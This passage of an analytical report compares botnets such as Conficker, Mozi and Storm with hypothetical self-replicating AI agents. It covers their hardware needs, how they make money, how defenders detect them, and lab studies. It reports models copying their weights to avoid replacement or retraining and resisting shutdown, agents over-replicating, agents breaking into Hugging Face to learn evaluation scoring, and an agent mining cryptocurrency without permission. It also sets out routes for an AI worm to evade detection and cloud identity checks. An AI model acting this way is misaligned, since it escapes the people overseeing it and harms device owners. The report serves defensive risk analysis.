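Asghari and colleagues compared these countries with the rest of their sample of 62 and found that the programmes had no visible effect on how fast Conficker grew, how far it spread or how quickly it declined. The difference in decline rates had a p-value of 0.54, so chance could easily explain it. With so few countries running programmes, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but it should have detected a large one.

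The providers may not have acted on the Conficker data. People involved in the German and Dutch programmes said that they had passed it on, but a provider had little reason to spend money on a botnet that could no longer receive orders. This was short-sighted, because the machines were still vulnerable. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus also appeared in the Conficker records, though the overlap was only 6% in a day-by-day comparison. Two North American providers that did warn their customers said that some ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected.

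Differences between countries had more to do with software piracy and general technical development, which together explained 78% of the variation in peak infection among users of vulnerable Windows versions. People with pirated copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates. Asghari and colleagues conclude that automatic updates and cleanup are among the strongest tools because they don't rely on the owner.

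The same incentive problem could hinder efforts to remove a rogue AI population. A provider might leave the copies on its network alone if they appeared harmless, or if defenders had already cut them off from one another.

### Does a worm that never changes always lose?

Conficker became easier to contain almost as soon as its author stopped writing new versions. The Working Group could then register domains months ahead without worrying that an update would make its lists useless, although some national registries eventually lost patience and stopped helping with Conficker C.

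Unchanging code also helped with removing the existing copies, but much more slowly. Conficker infected Windows XP, Vista and a few other old versions, so it had fewer new computers to infect as people moved to Windows 7. But people with infected computers seem to have replaced them more slowly than other people replaced theirs. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the market share of XP and Vista, and the two rates of decline were only weakly correlated.

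Some old machines may stay in use for decades. Carhart and Hoff (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT*, report that Conficker is still spreading in factories and other industrial sites. They work for Dragos, which sells help with such infections, and they give no total for the number of infections, but their explanation is convincing. A refinery may still run a control system from 2003 because replacing it would cost millions and require a shutdown. The system's manufacturer may forbid software changes, and a visiting technician's USB drive can reinfect a newly cleaned network.

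Isolating a network can even protect a worm. WannaCry, a ransomware worm from 2017, had a kill switch that stopped it if it could reach a certain domain. A researcher registered the domain, which slowed the outbreak on the open internet. Carhart and Hoff still find copies spreading on industrial networks with no internet access, where the worm can't reach the domain.

Mozi is a stronger counterexample because its numbers are not falling. It is a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices that first appeared in 2019. Each infected device stores the malware and passes it to the next, so there is no central download server to seize. In late 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update that removed the malware from infected devices, and many people thought this had ended the botnet.

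*MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, monitored Mozi for 10 months in 2025 and found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day. Earlier studies had found 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022. *MoZombie* found no new malware or instructions, and the newest flaw Mozi exploited dated from 2022. Half of the infections lasted less than about 10 hours, but Mozi survives because it infects devices about as fast as it loses them.

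Its supply of victims doesn't seem to be shrinking. In September 2025 infections jumped in Pakistan, where the number of infected addresses at one internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that old devices with known flaws had recently gone online there. So a lack of updates weakens a worm only when vulnerable machines leave the internet faster than new ones join. That eventually happened with the Windows computers that Conficker infected, but it doesn't seem to be happening with cheap household devices.

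An abandoned botnet can also come under someone's control again. Devices infected with Mozi still follow their old instructions, and Mohammed and colleagues think the botnet's creators could revive it. Some of the people fighting Conficker feared that a government might break the worm's protections and take it over.

### What carries over to copies that can rewrite themselves

Conficker and Mozi could keep copying themselves without anyone's orders, and there is no obvious reason why AI agents would need orders either. Losing the operator would therefore probably not remove the agents' copies. The main doubt is whether those copies could go unnoticed. Conficker lasted on computers that nobody looked after, and it used so little processing power and bandwidth that owners had no reason to investigate. A replica running a large model would be much harder to overlook.

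The lesson about frozen code is less likely to carry over, because it applies to AI agents only if they also stop changing when no human is updating them. An AI worm that writes new attacks, like the one Guan and colleagues built in the laboratory, might keep changing. If it could also get around new defences, it would resemble Conficker in its first five months, when its author responded to defenders within days or weeks, rather than the Conficker of later years.

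A worm might not have to change much to keep spreading. Conficker declined partly because it had no good way into Windows 7, and one new attack that worked on Windows 7 could have let it infect many more machines. A person would have had to write that update for Conficker, whereas Guan and colleagues report that their worm used public security advisories to exploit three flaws that became known after its model's training had ended.

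Rewriting its own code is also risky for a worm. Morris ruined his worm by getting one number wrong, and an AI agent that edited its own code could make a similar mistake and pass it on to its copies. If the copies shared improvements, defenders might be able to send a harmful update through the same channel, as someone did with Mozi. But code that cannot change keeps its mistakes. Morris's worm could not slow down when machines began to fail, whereas a capable agent might notice the problem and fix it.

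No past worm has invented new methods on its own, so none tests any of this. Some worms improved under human direction, and others spread for years without it. Conficker's methods changed only while a person was writing new versions. Some older malware does alter itself automatically. Sality, a virus from 2003 that Carhart and Hoff still find in industrial networks, changes its appearance from copy to copy to evade antivirus software, but it spreads only in the ways its programmers built in.

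## Profit as a botnet's motive and its weak point

Most botnet operators do it for money. Conficker's author, for example, may have stopped updating the worm because its fake antivirus product had earned enough. Defenders can therefore attack a botnet by making it unprofitable, without touching its machines.

### What a spam botnet earned

Early estimates of botnet income were mostly guesses. Joshua Corman of IBM said spam from Storm, a peer-to-peer botnet, was earning "millions and millions of dollars every day". In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues checked his claim by joining the botnet.

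Storm's operators sent orders from a few master servers to infected machines called proxies, which passed them to the machines that sent the spam. Any infected machine that outsiders could reach might become a proxy, so the researchers infected eight virtual machines and waited for spam senders to connect. They edited the orders passing through these machines, replacing links to an online pharmacy with links to a harmless copy of it. They counted a sale whenever someone reached the copy's purchase page, which probably overstates sales a little.

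Over 26 days the botnet sent almost 350 million of these edited pharmacy emails, which led to 28 sales, about one for every 12 million messages. The orders would have brought in $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that they had handled 1.5% of Storm's traffic, so the whole pharmacy campaign was probably earning about $7,000 a day.

The pharmacy would have kept about half of that revenue. Hiring a botnet to send those 350 million messages would have cost more than $25,000 at the going rate of just under $80 per million, around ten times what the messages brought in. Kanich and colleagues infer that Storm's operators were running the campaign themselves, and that their margin may have been thin enough for a new defence to wipe it out. They warn against applying their figures to other campaigns, and 28 sales is a tiny sample, but the figures still make revenue of millions of dollars a day look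 very unlikely.

### Three banks handled most of the money

By 2010 many spammers had stopped running their own shops and instead advertised for businesses that built the websites, took the payments and shipped the goods. The spammers earned a commission, typically 30 to 50% of each sale, so they earned nothing from a business that couldn't take payments.

In 2011, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced this money in *Click Trajectories*. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam, worked out which businesses were behind them, and placed more than 100 orders for pills, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They got bank details for 76 of the purchases, which had gone through 13 banks. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

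Other parts of the business were also concentrated but much easier to replace. A single registrar had sold almost 40% of the domains, but a spammer could buy a new domain elsewhere for as little as $1. Hijacked computers cost about $200 per thousand in Western countries and $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia. But a new merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took days or weeks to set up, and few banks wanted such customers. The banks were therefore the chokepoint, and the hijacked computers were among the cheapest things to replace.

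### What happened when the card networks acted

In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods and raised its fines. Around the same time, companies whose products were being counterfeited began making test purchases. Each purchase revealed which merchant account had received the money, and the company could complain to Visa or MasterCard, which put pressure on the bank that held the account.

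McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 of the businesses behind the spam for two years and obtained records of the complaints. In all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. They then checked what happened to the next purchase from the same seller:

| | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
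| Seller used the same bank | 11% | 36% |
| Seller used a different bank | 69% | 46% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks rather than close, but changing banks was expensive. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account could forfeit more than $1 million.

The pirated software business came close to collapse. One large manufacturer complained about every new bank account the sellers opened, until banks had little reason to take them on. In late 2011 a member of a Russian-language forum reported that all the programmes selling pirated software had closed, but two survived by dropping that manufacturer's products, which left it with no grounds to complain.

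Pharmacies had more money and adapted better. They disguised drug sales as sales of cosmetics or groceries, phoned new customers to check that they were real, and demanded scans of identity documents. These precautions also drove away buyers, and one spammer said only about 10% of his orders were now going through. Another wrote that "Visa is burning us with napalm". The sellers' payment processors kept improving their defences. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes blacklists that the processors shared to block investigators' test purchases.

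This research tracked sellers rather than botnets, so it doesn't show how many spammers gave up. But it suggests that cutting off payments works best when the effort is sustained and covers the whole market.

Cutting off card payments may work less well on current botnets. The operators of the four botnets that police targeted in March 2026 sold access to hijacked devices to other criminals, who are probably more willing to pay in cryptocurrency than people ordering pills. The software sellers who tried to switch to Bitcoin in 2012 failed. Police can still freeze criminals' cryptocurrency, as they did in Operation Endgame.

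### Why profit makes operators quit, and makes them careful

An operator who wants money will stop when the botnet no longer pays, or when something else pays better. Defenders can therefore succeed by making a botnet less profitable, even if they can't make it impossible to run. Lower income leaves the infected machines infected, but it may persuade the person who writes the updates to quit. Conficker became easier to contain once nobody was updating it.

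Profit also gives operators a reason to keep infected machines working. A broken computer can't send spam, and an owner who notices a problem may have the machine cleaned. Conficker left computers usable, whereas the Morris worm, which earned its author nothing, did not.

This restraint is fairly weak, because at the 2011 prices a hijacked computer cost between half a cent and 20 cents to replace. An operator would lose almost nothing by wrecking one and would only have to avoid wrecking most of them. The restraint also doesn't protect the owner. The ransomware that GameOver Zeus spread was profitable because the computers still worked well enough to show a ransom demand.

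### Does an AI agent need money?

An agent that rents its computers needs money to pay for them. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a chip that can run one of their smaller models costs $1 to $2 an hour, so the Storm botnet's $7,000 a day would have paid for roughly 150 to 290 replicas. Without savings or an outside backer, a population of agents on rented computers can grow only if the average replica earns more than its rent.

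A rogue agent that rents cloud servers has to get money from someone and then pay the cloud company, which may also check the customer's identity. Any of these steps could stop it, and closing one cloud account could shut down every replica running on it. An agent that sold something to ordinary people by card would need banks to process the payments, as the spammers did. But it might instead steal cryptocurrency, pay with stolen cards, or get a person to open accounts for it.

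An agent that steals its computing power does not need money to run, so cutting off its income would not stop it. It could still make money, however. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 paper in which researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had mined cryptocurrency without permission.

If a rogue agent is trying to keep itself running, a replica on a stolen machine has a reason to keep that machine working, because the replica would stop if the machine did. This reason might be stronger than a botnet operator's, since computers that can run a large model are much scarcer than computers that can send spam. It wouldn't apply to household cameras or routers that the agent used only for attacks.

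### Do AI models try to copy themselves?

AI models have sometimes tried to copy themselves in tests designed to give them a reason to. Air and colleagues describe two experiments from 2024. In one, Meinke and colleagues found that some models tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. In the other, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its own tests up to 2025, even as models became much better at the skills involved.

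*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test that didn't tell models to copy themselves. The test put 21 models in charge of a service running on Kubernetes, a system that manages many copies of a program across a group of computers. Each model went through two scenarios ten times. In the first, requests arrived too fast and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. In the second, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep the service available.

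Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the models had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. They base this mainly on how often a model made more copies than it needed, which was usually three:

| Model | Too many copies, heavy load | Too many copies, shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
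| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |

These results provide little evidence about whether any model wants to spread. Adding copies is the normal way to handle a heavy load, and the agent's instructions in the second scenario described its "primary mission" as keeping the service continuously available. Zhang and colleagues counted the task as complete only if the agent set up a new group of copies beyond the reach of the shutdowns. The models were mostly overdoing a sensible response. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which describes tests of the same kind, calls the decision to replicate "autonomous intent", but that term overstates what amounts to adding servers when a queue gets too long.

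The evidence that models copied themselves to survive is also thin. In a variation on the first scenario, the researchers forbade the agents to use any of the cluster's resources, and o4-mini replicated in two of ten trials, down from nine. When they added that a failing agent would be shut down and replaced, o4-mini replicated in three. A difference of one trial could easily be chance. The researchers also praise the Claude models for obeying the ban perfectly, but their results show Claude Sonnet 4 adding copies in all ten trials.

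Some of the excess copying seems to happen because models don't wait for new copies to start before adding more. The small model Qwen3-8b made too many copies in 70% of heavy-load trials without step-by-step reasoning and in 50% with it. In one case with reasoning on, it checked whether its new copies had started before adding more.

Training may also affect what a model tries to preserve. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to identify with one thing, such as their weights or a single running instance. Models trained to identify with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than the original models to reject an operation that would end those weights. But the trained models mostly became more willing to accept changes to things they did not identify with. So a model could resist its own shutdown without trying to preserve any copies of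 itself.

### A wish to spread, or a task that makes spreading useful

An agent might copy itself only as a means to complete some other task. Air and colleagues point out that an agent with a long task does better if it survives longer and controls more resources, and that AI companies are training models for longer tasks. Even harmful behaviour can have a mundane aim. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have done so mainly to learn how an evaluation was scored.

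An agent's reason for copying itself matters to defenders, because an agent that does so only to finish a task may stop once the task is done or more copies no longer help. That would be the closest equivalent to a botnet operator who quits when the botnet stops making money. An agent that valued copies for their own sake would have no such stopping point.

But a task can also make the agent replicate more as it loses copies. Claude Sonnet 4 made an average of two new copies per trial under heavy load, and 6.3 when something was shutting its copies down. The two scenarios differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive. A botnet operator who keeps losing machines earns less and may give up, whereas an agent told to keep a service running may replicate faster in response. In the growth model, raising r would then raise b as well.

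### Which AI scenarios lose the weak point

A criminal who uses AI to run an ordinary botnet still needs it to make money and most of the infected machines to work. Financial pressure could discourage a criminal from releasing an AI worm for profit or updating it, but it might not stop copies that can already spread by themselves.

A rogue agent that rents computers has the same financial weak point as a botnet run for profit, whatever the agent's goals are, for as long as it has to pay for them. An agent that runs on stolen computers doesn't have this weak point, but it would still have reason to look after its scarce GPU machines if it needed them later.

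Both the weak point and the restraint disappear if agents run on stolen machines they don't need to keep. A government might release such agents for sabotage, or an agent might need the machines only for a short attack. An agent could also ruin its hosts by accident, by making far more copies than it needs, much as the Morris worm did.

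## How much hardware a botnet needs and how much an AI model needs

An agent that steals its computers doesn't need money, but it needs computers that can run it. Botnet operators have rarely had this problem, because their malware runs on almost any device. Many people who expect AI agents to be easier to contain than botnets rely on this difference, which the security trainer Rob T. Lee calls a "leash".

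### The size of a bot and the size of a model

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph of text. Mirai did more and was still only on the order of 100 kilobytes. A security camera with a few dozen megabytes of memory can hold a program that size and keep working.

A model's size depends on its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and on how many bits each one takes up:

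memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers usually release models at 16 bits per parameter. Anyone can then round the parameters to 4 bits each, which is called quantisation and loses some accuracy. A model with 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up 54 GB at 16 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Even the 4-bit version is over 100,000 times the size of Mirai.

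A worm that carries its model also has to send it to each new machine. Sending a 54 GB model over a 100 Mbit/s line takes 72 minutes. The same line could send Mirai in about a hundredth of a second.

| Parameters | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits | Time to send the 4-bit version at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | 40 seconds |
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB | 6 minutes |
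| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes |
| 5 trillion | 10,000 GB | 2,500 GB | 56 hours |

Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some frontier models probably have more than 5 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone would fill 32 H100 chips with 80 GB of memory each. A model of that size can't run on hijacked household devices, so the question is what a much smaller one could do.

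In practice a model needs more memory than the formula gives. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes installing a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap single-board computer with 4 GB of memory. At 4 bits per parameter the formula gives 0.5 GB, but the file took up 768 MB and memory use peaked at about 1.3 GB. The 4-billion-parameter version needed an estimated 3.6 GB, but the board had only 3 GB to spare. A running model also stores intermediate results for all the text it is working on, so longer tasks need more memory, and an agent's tasks tend to be long.

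The 1-billion-parameter model ran surprisingly well, writing about 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, faster than Saxton reads, while the board went on running his lights. But it would have made a poor agent. Saxton gave it a list of three devices it could control and told it to refuse requests for anything else. When he asked for the garage light, which wasn't on the list, the model produced a command to switch the light on.

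### Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices

The best evidence on models between these extremes is a study that Zhou and Freeman published at Anthropic on 12 October 2026. They split self-replication into finding a target, breaking in, getting a model running on the new machine, and spreading from there. They tested separately whether cheap devices could run a useful model and whether a model could spread.

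For the hardware test, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes with 4 GB of memory each, at about $55 a box. The model, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, takes up 13 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so no single box could hold it. The researchers gave each box a few of the model's layers, and each box did its part of the calculation and passed the result to the next one.

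Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, they would take about 43 minutes to produce 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, and would produce about 34,000 tokens in a day. This version of Gemma uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token, and a model of the same size that used all of them would be slower.

A second experiment tested whether Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, could set up inference on hardware it had not seen before. It succeeded on eight of nine types, which ranged from a small hobbyist board to a Mac and a PC with a high-end gaming card, according to 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet. The agent had to choose suitable software, find versions that worked together and deal with errors specific to each machine. A botnet's author does the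 equivalent work in advance by preparing a version of the malware for each kind of processor.

Qwen installed a different model instead of copying itself. *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a summary by the security company Red Code, identifies that model as Llama 3.1 8B, an older model of about the same size.

Qwen also did better when it could build on earlier attempts. Its success rate rose from about 45% to between 61% and 84% over six generations when the researchers let each new instance inherit the previous one's code, working environment and short notes on what had failed. Giving Qwen a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, as an adviser made no measurable difference. According to 爱范儿, this was because the small models often didn't know what to ask.

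The third experiment tested the whole cycle on eight firewalled cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The researchers placed a worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle. Smaller models could do individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

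### What the experiments leave out

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists two important simplifications in the worm experiment. Each imitation device had an open debugging port that accepted commands without a login, so the worm didn't have to break in. Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the results as an upper bound. The model directing the worm ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to run it.

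Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still didn't demonstrate self-replication. According to Nolan, Kurtzer's reasons were that Anthropic's own software launched the agents, the researchers told them to spread, and the target machines required no password.

Many cheap TV boxes come with the same port open, and Kimwolf spread through it, so the objection about passwords is weaker than it sounds. The instruction to spread matters for whether an AI would spread on its own, but a criminal releasing an AI worm would give the same instruction.

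The separate server is a more serious problem because it gives the worm a chokepoint, just as a command server does for a botnet. The model that directs the copying would have to run on the infected devices to remove that chokepoint. GLM-5.2 was too large to run on them, and the models that might have fitted could not complete the cycle. Zhou and Freeman write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

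### How fast a worm on TV boxes could grow

To estimate how fast such a worm might spread, the researchers combined the speed of the real TV boxes with the amount of computing an installation took. The result was 28 to 51 hours per installation for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for the 26-billion-parameter Gemma. These figures cover only getting the model running, so finding the next device, breaking in and sending the weights would take extra time.

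If every copy makes one more copy in that time, the population doubles every one to six days. Growing from one copy to a million takes about 20 doublings (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). That would take about 23 days if each doubling takes 28 hours, 60 days if it takes three days, and about four months if it takes 150 hours.

A worm that doubles every three days takes 60 days to reach about a million copies, but defenders would have less time than that to respond because they would see little of it for most of that period. It has about 1,000 copies after a month and 33,000 after 45 days, and it makes the other 97% in the last 15 days.

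How fast infected devices must disappear to stop this depends heavily on the doubling time. 爱范儿 cites research on internet providers that cut infected customers off from most of the internet and told them how to clean their devices. These customers removed 92% of infections within 14 days, compared with 74% when providers did not notify them. If infected devices disappear at a constant rate, the daily r is 0.18 with the quarantine and 0.10 without it.

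| Doubling time with no removals | Without quarantine | With quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | Doubles every 1.4 days | Doubles every 1.7 days |
| 3 days | Doubles every 5 days | Doubles every 2 weeks |
| 150 hours | Doubles every 6 to 7 weeks | Shrinks |

So quarantine would hardly slow the fastest worm but would defeat the slowest. The break-even doubling time is about 3.8 days, which is within the range for Gemma. These removal rates are probably too high, however, because they come from research on Mirai, which disappears when the owner restarts the device. A worm that saved several gigabytes of weights to storage might come back after a restart. Many providers would also have to take part, and providers may have done little about Conficker.

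### How many suitable machines there are

Kimwolf had more than 2 million devices at its peak. If each group of 15 devices ran one copy of the 26-billion-parameter model, the botnet could run about 133,000 copies. A million copies would need 15 million devices. BadBox 2.0, another botnet built largely on cheap Android devices, had more than 10 million when Google sued its operators in 2025, which would still not be enough. A worm like this would therefore probably reach its ceiling, K, before it had made a million copies.

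A botnet could run more copies of a smaller model. At 4 bits per parameter, a 9-billion-parameter model is slightly too big for one 4 GB box, but it might fit across three. If so, Kimwolf's devices could run nearly 700,000 copies.

These populations would have less computing power than their number of copies suggests. According to 爱范儿, all of Kimwolf's devices together have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, which would fit in five ordinary AI servers. At the $1 to $2 an hour that Air and colleagues give for a suitable chip, renting 40 would cost about $1,000 to $2,000 a day. TV boxes are therefore a poor source of computing power. Their advantage to a rogue agent is that no company can switch them all off.

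Other machines are far more powerful but harder to reach:

- Data-centre chips: the research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. Most belong to a small number of companies with security teams and a strong interest in knowing what their chips are doing.
- Gaming cards: manufacturers ship tens of millions of graphics cards for PCs every year. Many have 8 GB of memory or more, enough for a 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. But home PCs usually sit behind a router, and people turn them off.
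- Exposed model servers: in January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 machines running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models, that anyone on the internet could reach.

The exposed servers may be the most attractive targets, since their owners have already set up the hardware and software. An agent might not have to break in, because it could send requests to the owner's model if that model was good enough. It would lose access when the owner closed the port.

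Nobody knows how many gaming PCs a worm could infect. If 100 million had a suitable card and 1% of those were vulnerable, there would be a million targets, each able to run a copy on its own and many times faster than a group of TV boxes. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that gaming PCs could matter more than TV boxes if a worm had a good way into them.

Controlling a machine with a GPU doesn't guarantee a working copy either. In a separate test by Guan and colleagues, an agent started with full administrator access to 32 simulated GPU machines. It succeeded in 68.8% of cases when the new copy had to run its own model, compared with 93.8% when the copy could use a model running elsewhere. If that difference held in practice, having to run a model locally would reduce b by about a quarter, even without any action by defenders.

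### What defenders could notice

An AI worm has to move a lot of data. Red Code suggests that network operators look for large model transfers, unusual traffic between devices and long-running inference on household electronics. For example, a provider could see a TV box uploading 13 GB of weights to an unrelated home, which would be abnormal for that kind of device.

Downloads are less conspicuous. An hour of high-definition video can use about 3 GB, so a box fetching a 4.5 GB model looks much like one streaming a film. If the worm downloaded its weights from a public website instead of carrying them, providers would see less unusual traffic, but the site's operators could remove the file or investigate who was suddenly downloading it.

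Splitting a model across boxes also creates constant traffic between them. Each box passes on only a few thousand numbers per token, so an internet provider would be more likely to notice that the same 15 homes never stopped exchanging data than to notice the amount. Delays between homes would slow the model down too. At 50 milliseconds per step, a round of 15 boxes adds 0.75 seconds to the 2.6 seconds each token already takes. If one owner unplugs a box, the copy stops until another device takes over that part of the model.

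Heat and electricity use may not reveal a model running on a small device. Saxton's board warmed from 54 to 68 degrees and did not have to slow down. A TV box uses only a few watts, so its owner would not notice the difference in the electricity bill. But if model weights fill most of the box's memory, it may struggle to play video, and the owner might restart it or throw it away. A high-end gaming card would be easier to notice, because its fans are loud and it can draw 450 watts, or nearly 11 kilowatt-hours a day if it runs constantly.

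Slow installation could also help defenders. A device that spends a day or two making errors while it tries to install a model gives monitoring software much more to detect than Mirai did. This helps only where someone monitors the device, which is rare in homes.

Some measures work before any worm exists. Britain and some other countries have banned default passwords on connected devices, which should gradually reduce K for both AI worms and ordinary botnets. The bans don't protect TV boxes that people have already bought, or those sold with an open debugging port.

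### Cryptocurrency miners, the nearest precedent

Criminals have run heavy computing on other people's machines for years. Cryptocurrency-mining malware uses a victim's processor to earn coins for its operator. Like an AI model, it slows the machine and uses electricity. If victims noticed the malware quickly, that would be good evidence that an AI worm would have trouble hiding.

Owners often don't notice cryptocurrency miners on their computers. In 2019 the security company Varonis investigated a mid-sized company where miners had infected almost all the servers and workstations. The first infection was more than a year old. One of the miners, which Varonis named Norman, stopped whenever a user opened the Windows Task Manager to see what was slowing the computer down. In 2024 the security company Aqua described Perfctl, which had been mining on Linux servers for at least three years and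 paused when someone logged in.

These cases show that a heavy computing load can go unnoticed for months or years, even on company machines with professional administrators. They don't give a typical detection time, because people rarely write a report about a miner they removed after an hour.

Hiding by running less often would hinder an AI worm more than a miner. Running half the time halves a miner's earnings, which its operator can accept, but it doubles the time a replica takes to make its next copy. If the replica would otherwise have doubled every three days, its b falls from 0.23 to about 0.12. The population would then take about five weeks to double if infections disappeared at 0.10 a day, as they did without quarantine, and would shrink with quarantine.

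A miner is also much easier to install than an AI model. The program is typically a few megabytes, each machine can work independently, and a weak processor only reduces the earnings. A model that doesn't fit in a machine's memory can't run there at a useful speed.

Cloud computing is different because the account holder is billed for the computing power a criminal uses. The security company Sysdig estimated in 2022 that for every dollar a criminal earned by mining on a hijacked cloud account, the victim paid about $53. Victims eventually notice bills like that, though sometimes only at the end of the month. Criminals can start mining well before then. When Google looked at 50 recently compromised cloud accounts in 2021, 86% had been used for mining, and in 58% of the cases the mining software was downloaded within 22 seconds of the compromise.

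### Checks on cloud customers

An agent could run a far larger model on rented cloud machines than on TV boxes, if it could get past the cloud company's checks.

In 2025 Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on RepliBench. The models were consistently good at using cloud providers' interfaces, but struggled to copy themselves onto the rented machines and to keep access to them. They also had trouble passing know-your-customer checks, in which a company asks for proof of identity. Models have improved a lot since then, so this is weak evidence about what the best ones can do now.

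Large cloud companies often give new customers no access to powerful GPUs until they request it, while some smaller providers accept cryptocurrency and require little more than an email address. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when they trained very large models. The reporting requirement would not catch a replica, because a replica only has to run a model, not train one. An agent could also look for a provider in a country without such rules.

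An agent could also avoid the checks by stealing an existing customer's account, as miners do. The customer has already proved who they are, so the remaining protection is that the customer or the cloud company might notice the usage. A company that spends millions on AI might not notice a few extra GPUs for some time.

For a rogue AI agent, money may be a smaller obstacle than identity. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, notes that a single reward for reporting a software flaw can be tens of thousands of dollars, enough to pay for several months of computing. The agent would need somewhere to receive it, but Rohlf thinks cryptocurrency might be sufficient.

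### How quickly the gap is closing

In October 2024 Rohlf judged autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because language models needed specific, powerful GPUs. He also thought that no existing model could find and exploit software flaws well enough to spread by itself. Two years later, a useful model had run on a stack of TV boxes, and Air and colleagues' agents had broken into test servers and copied themselves. Rohlf anticipated part of this change when he noted that an agent short of computing power could run at lower precision, as quantised models do.

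Zhou and Freeman estimate that the largest model cheap devices can jointly hold has about 30 billion parameters, which is still smaller than any model that can complete the full cycle. Small open-weight models have been gaining 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If that continues, one of them should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The Dispute Index notes that the researchers call this a rough estimate.

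By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a test in which a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed the cycle. The forecast period still had a few weeks left.

A small model could also match GLM-5.2 on the index without matching it at replication. Benchmarks mostly consist of separate problems, while replication is a long chain of steps in which one uncorrected mistake can ruin the attempt. If each of 20 steps worked 95% of the time, the whole chain would work only 36% of the time. The small models in Anthropic's tests failed in a similar way. But small improvements in reliability would make a large difference, since at 99% per step the chain would work 82% of the time. Inherited notes could also help a weaker model get past problems that an earlier copy had already solved.

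A small model that passed the same test would still have to break into real devices and run on them. 爱范儿 suggests a model able to do both might be a year or two away.

Air and colleagues expect each generation of models to bring self-replication closer to being possible on cheap hardware, and warn that containment becomes much harder once it is. They add that a capable agent could speed this up by training a smaller model to imitate it.

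Even as small models improve, the largest models won't run on TV boxes. At any given time, AI agents running on cheap devices will be much slower and much less capable than the models defenders can run in data centres. This should help defenders find and analyse the agents. It will help less with removing them, because many of the devices have owners who don't know about the infection and manufacturers that no longer issue updates.

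## Laboratory tests of AI agents that spread and adapt on their own

A copy needs hardware that can run it and a way to get there. Anthropic's worm did not have to break into the imitation devices used in its test. Other researchers have tested break-ins, copying or both, usually on proper servers.

### What researchers knew by early 2025

Black and colleagues used RepliBench to test separately the skills an agent would need to spread on its own. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups, covering skills such as renting cloud computers and getting model weights past simple security. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the groups, and on nine counting only the hardest versions of the tasks. A model got ten tries at each task and passed if any of them worked, so a model that succeeded on only 7% of its tries would pass about half the time. Black and colleagues concluded that the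 models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

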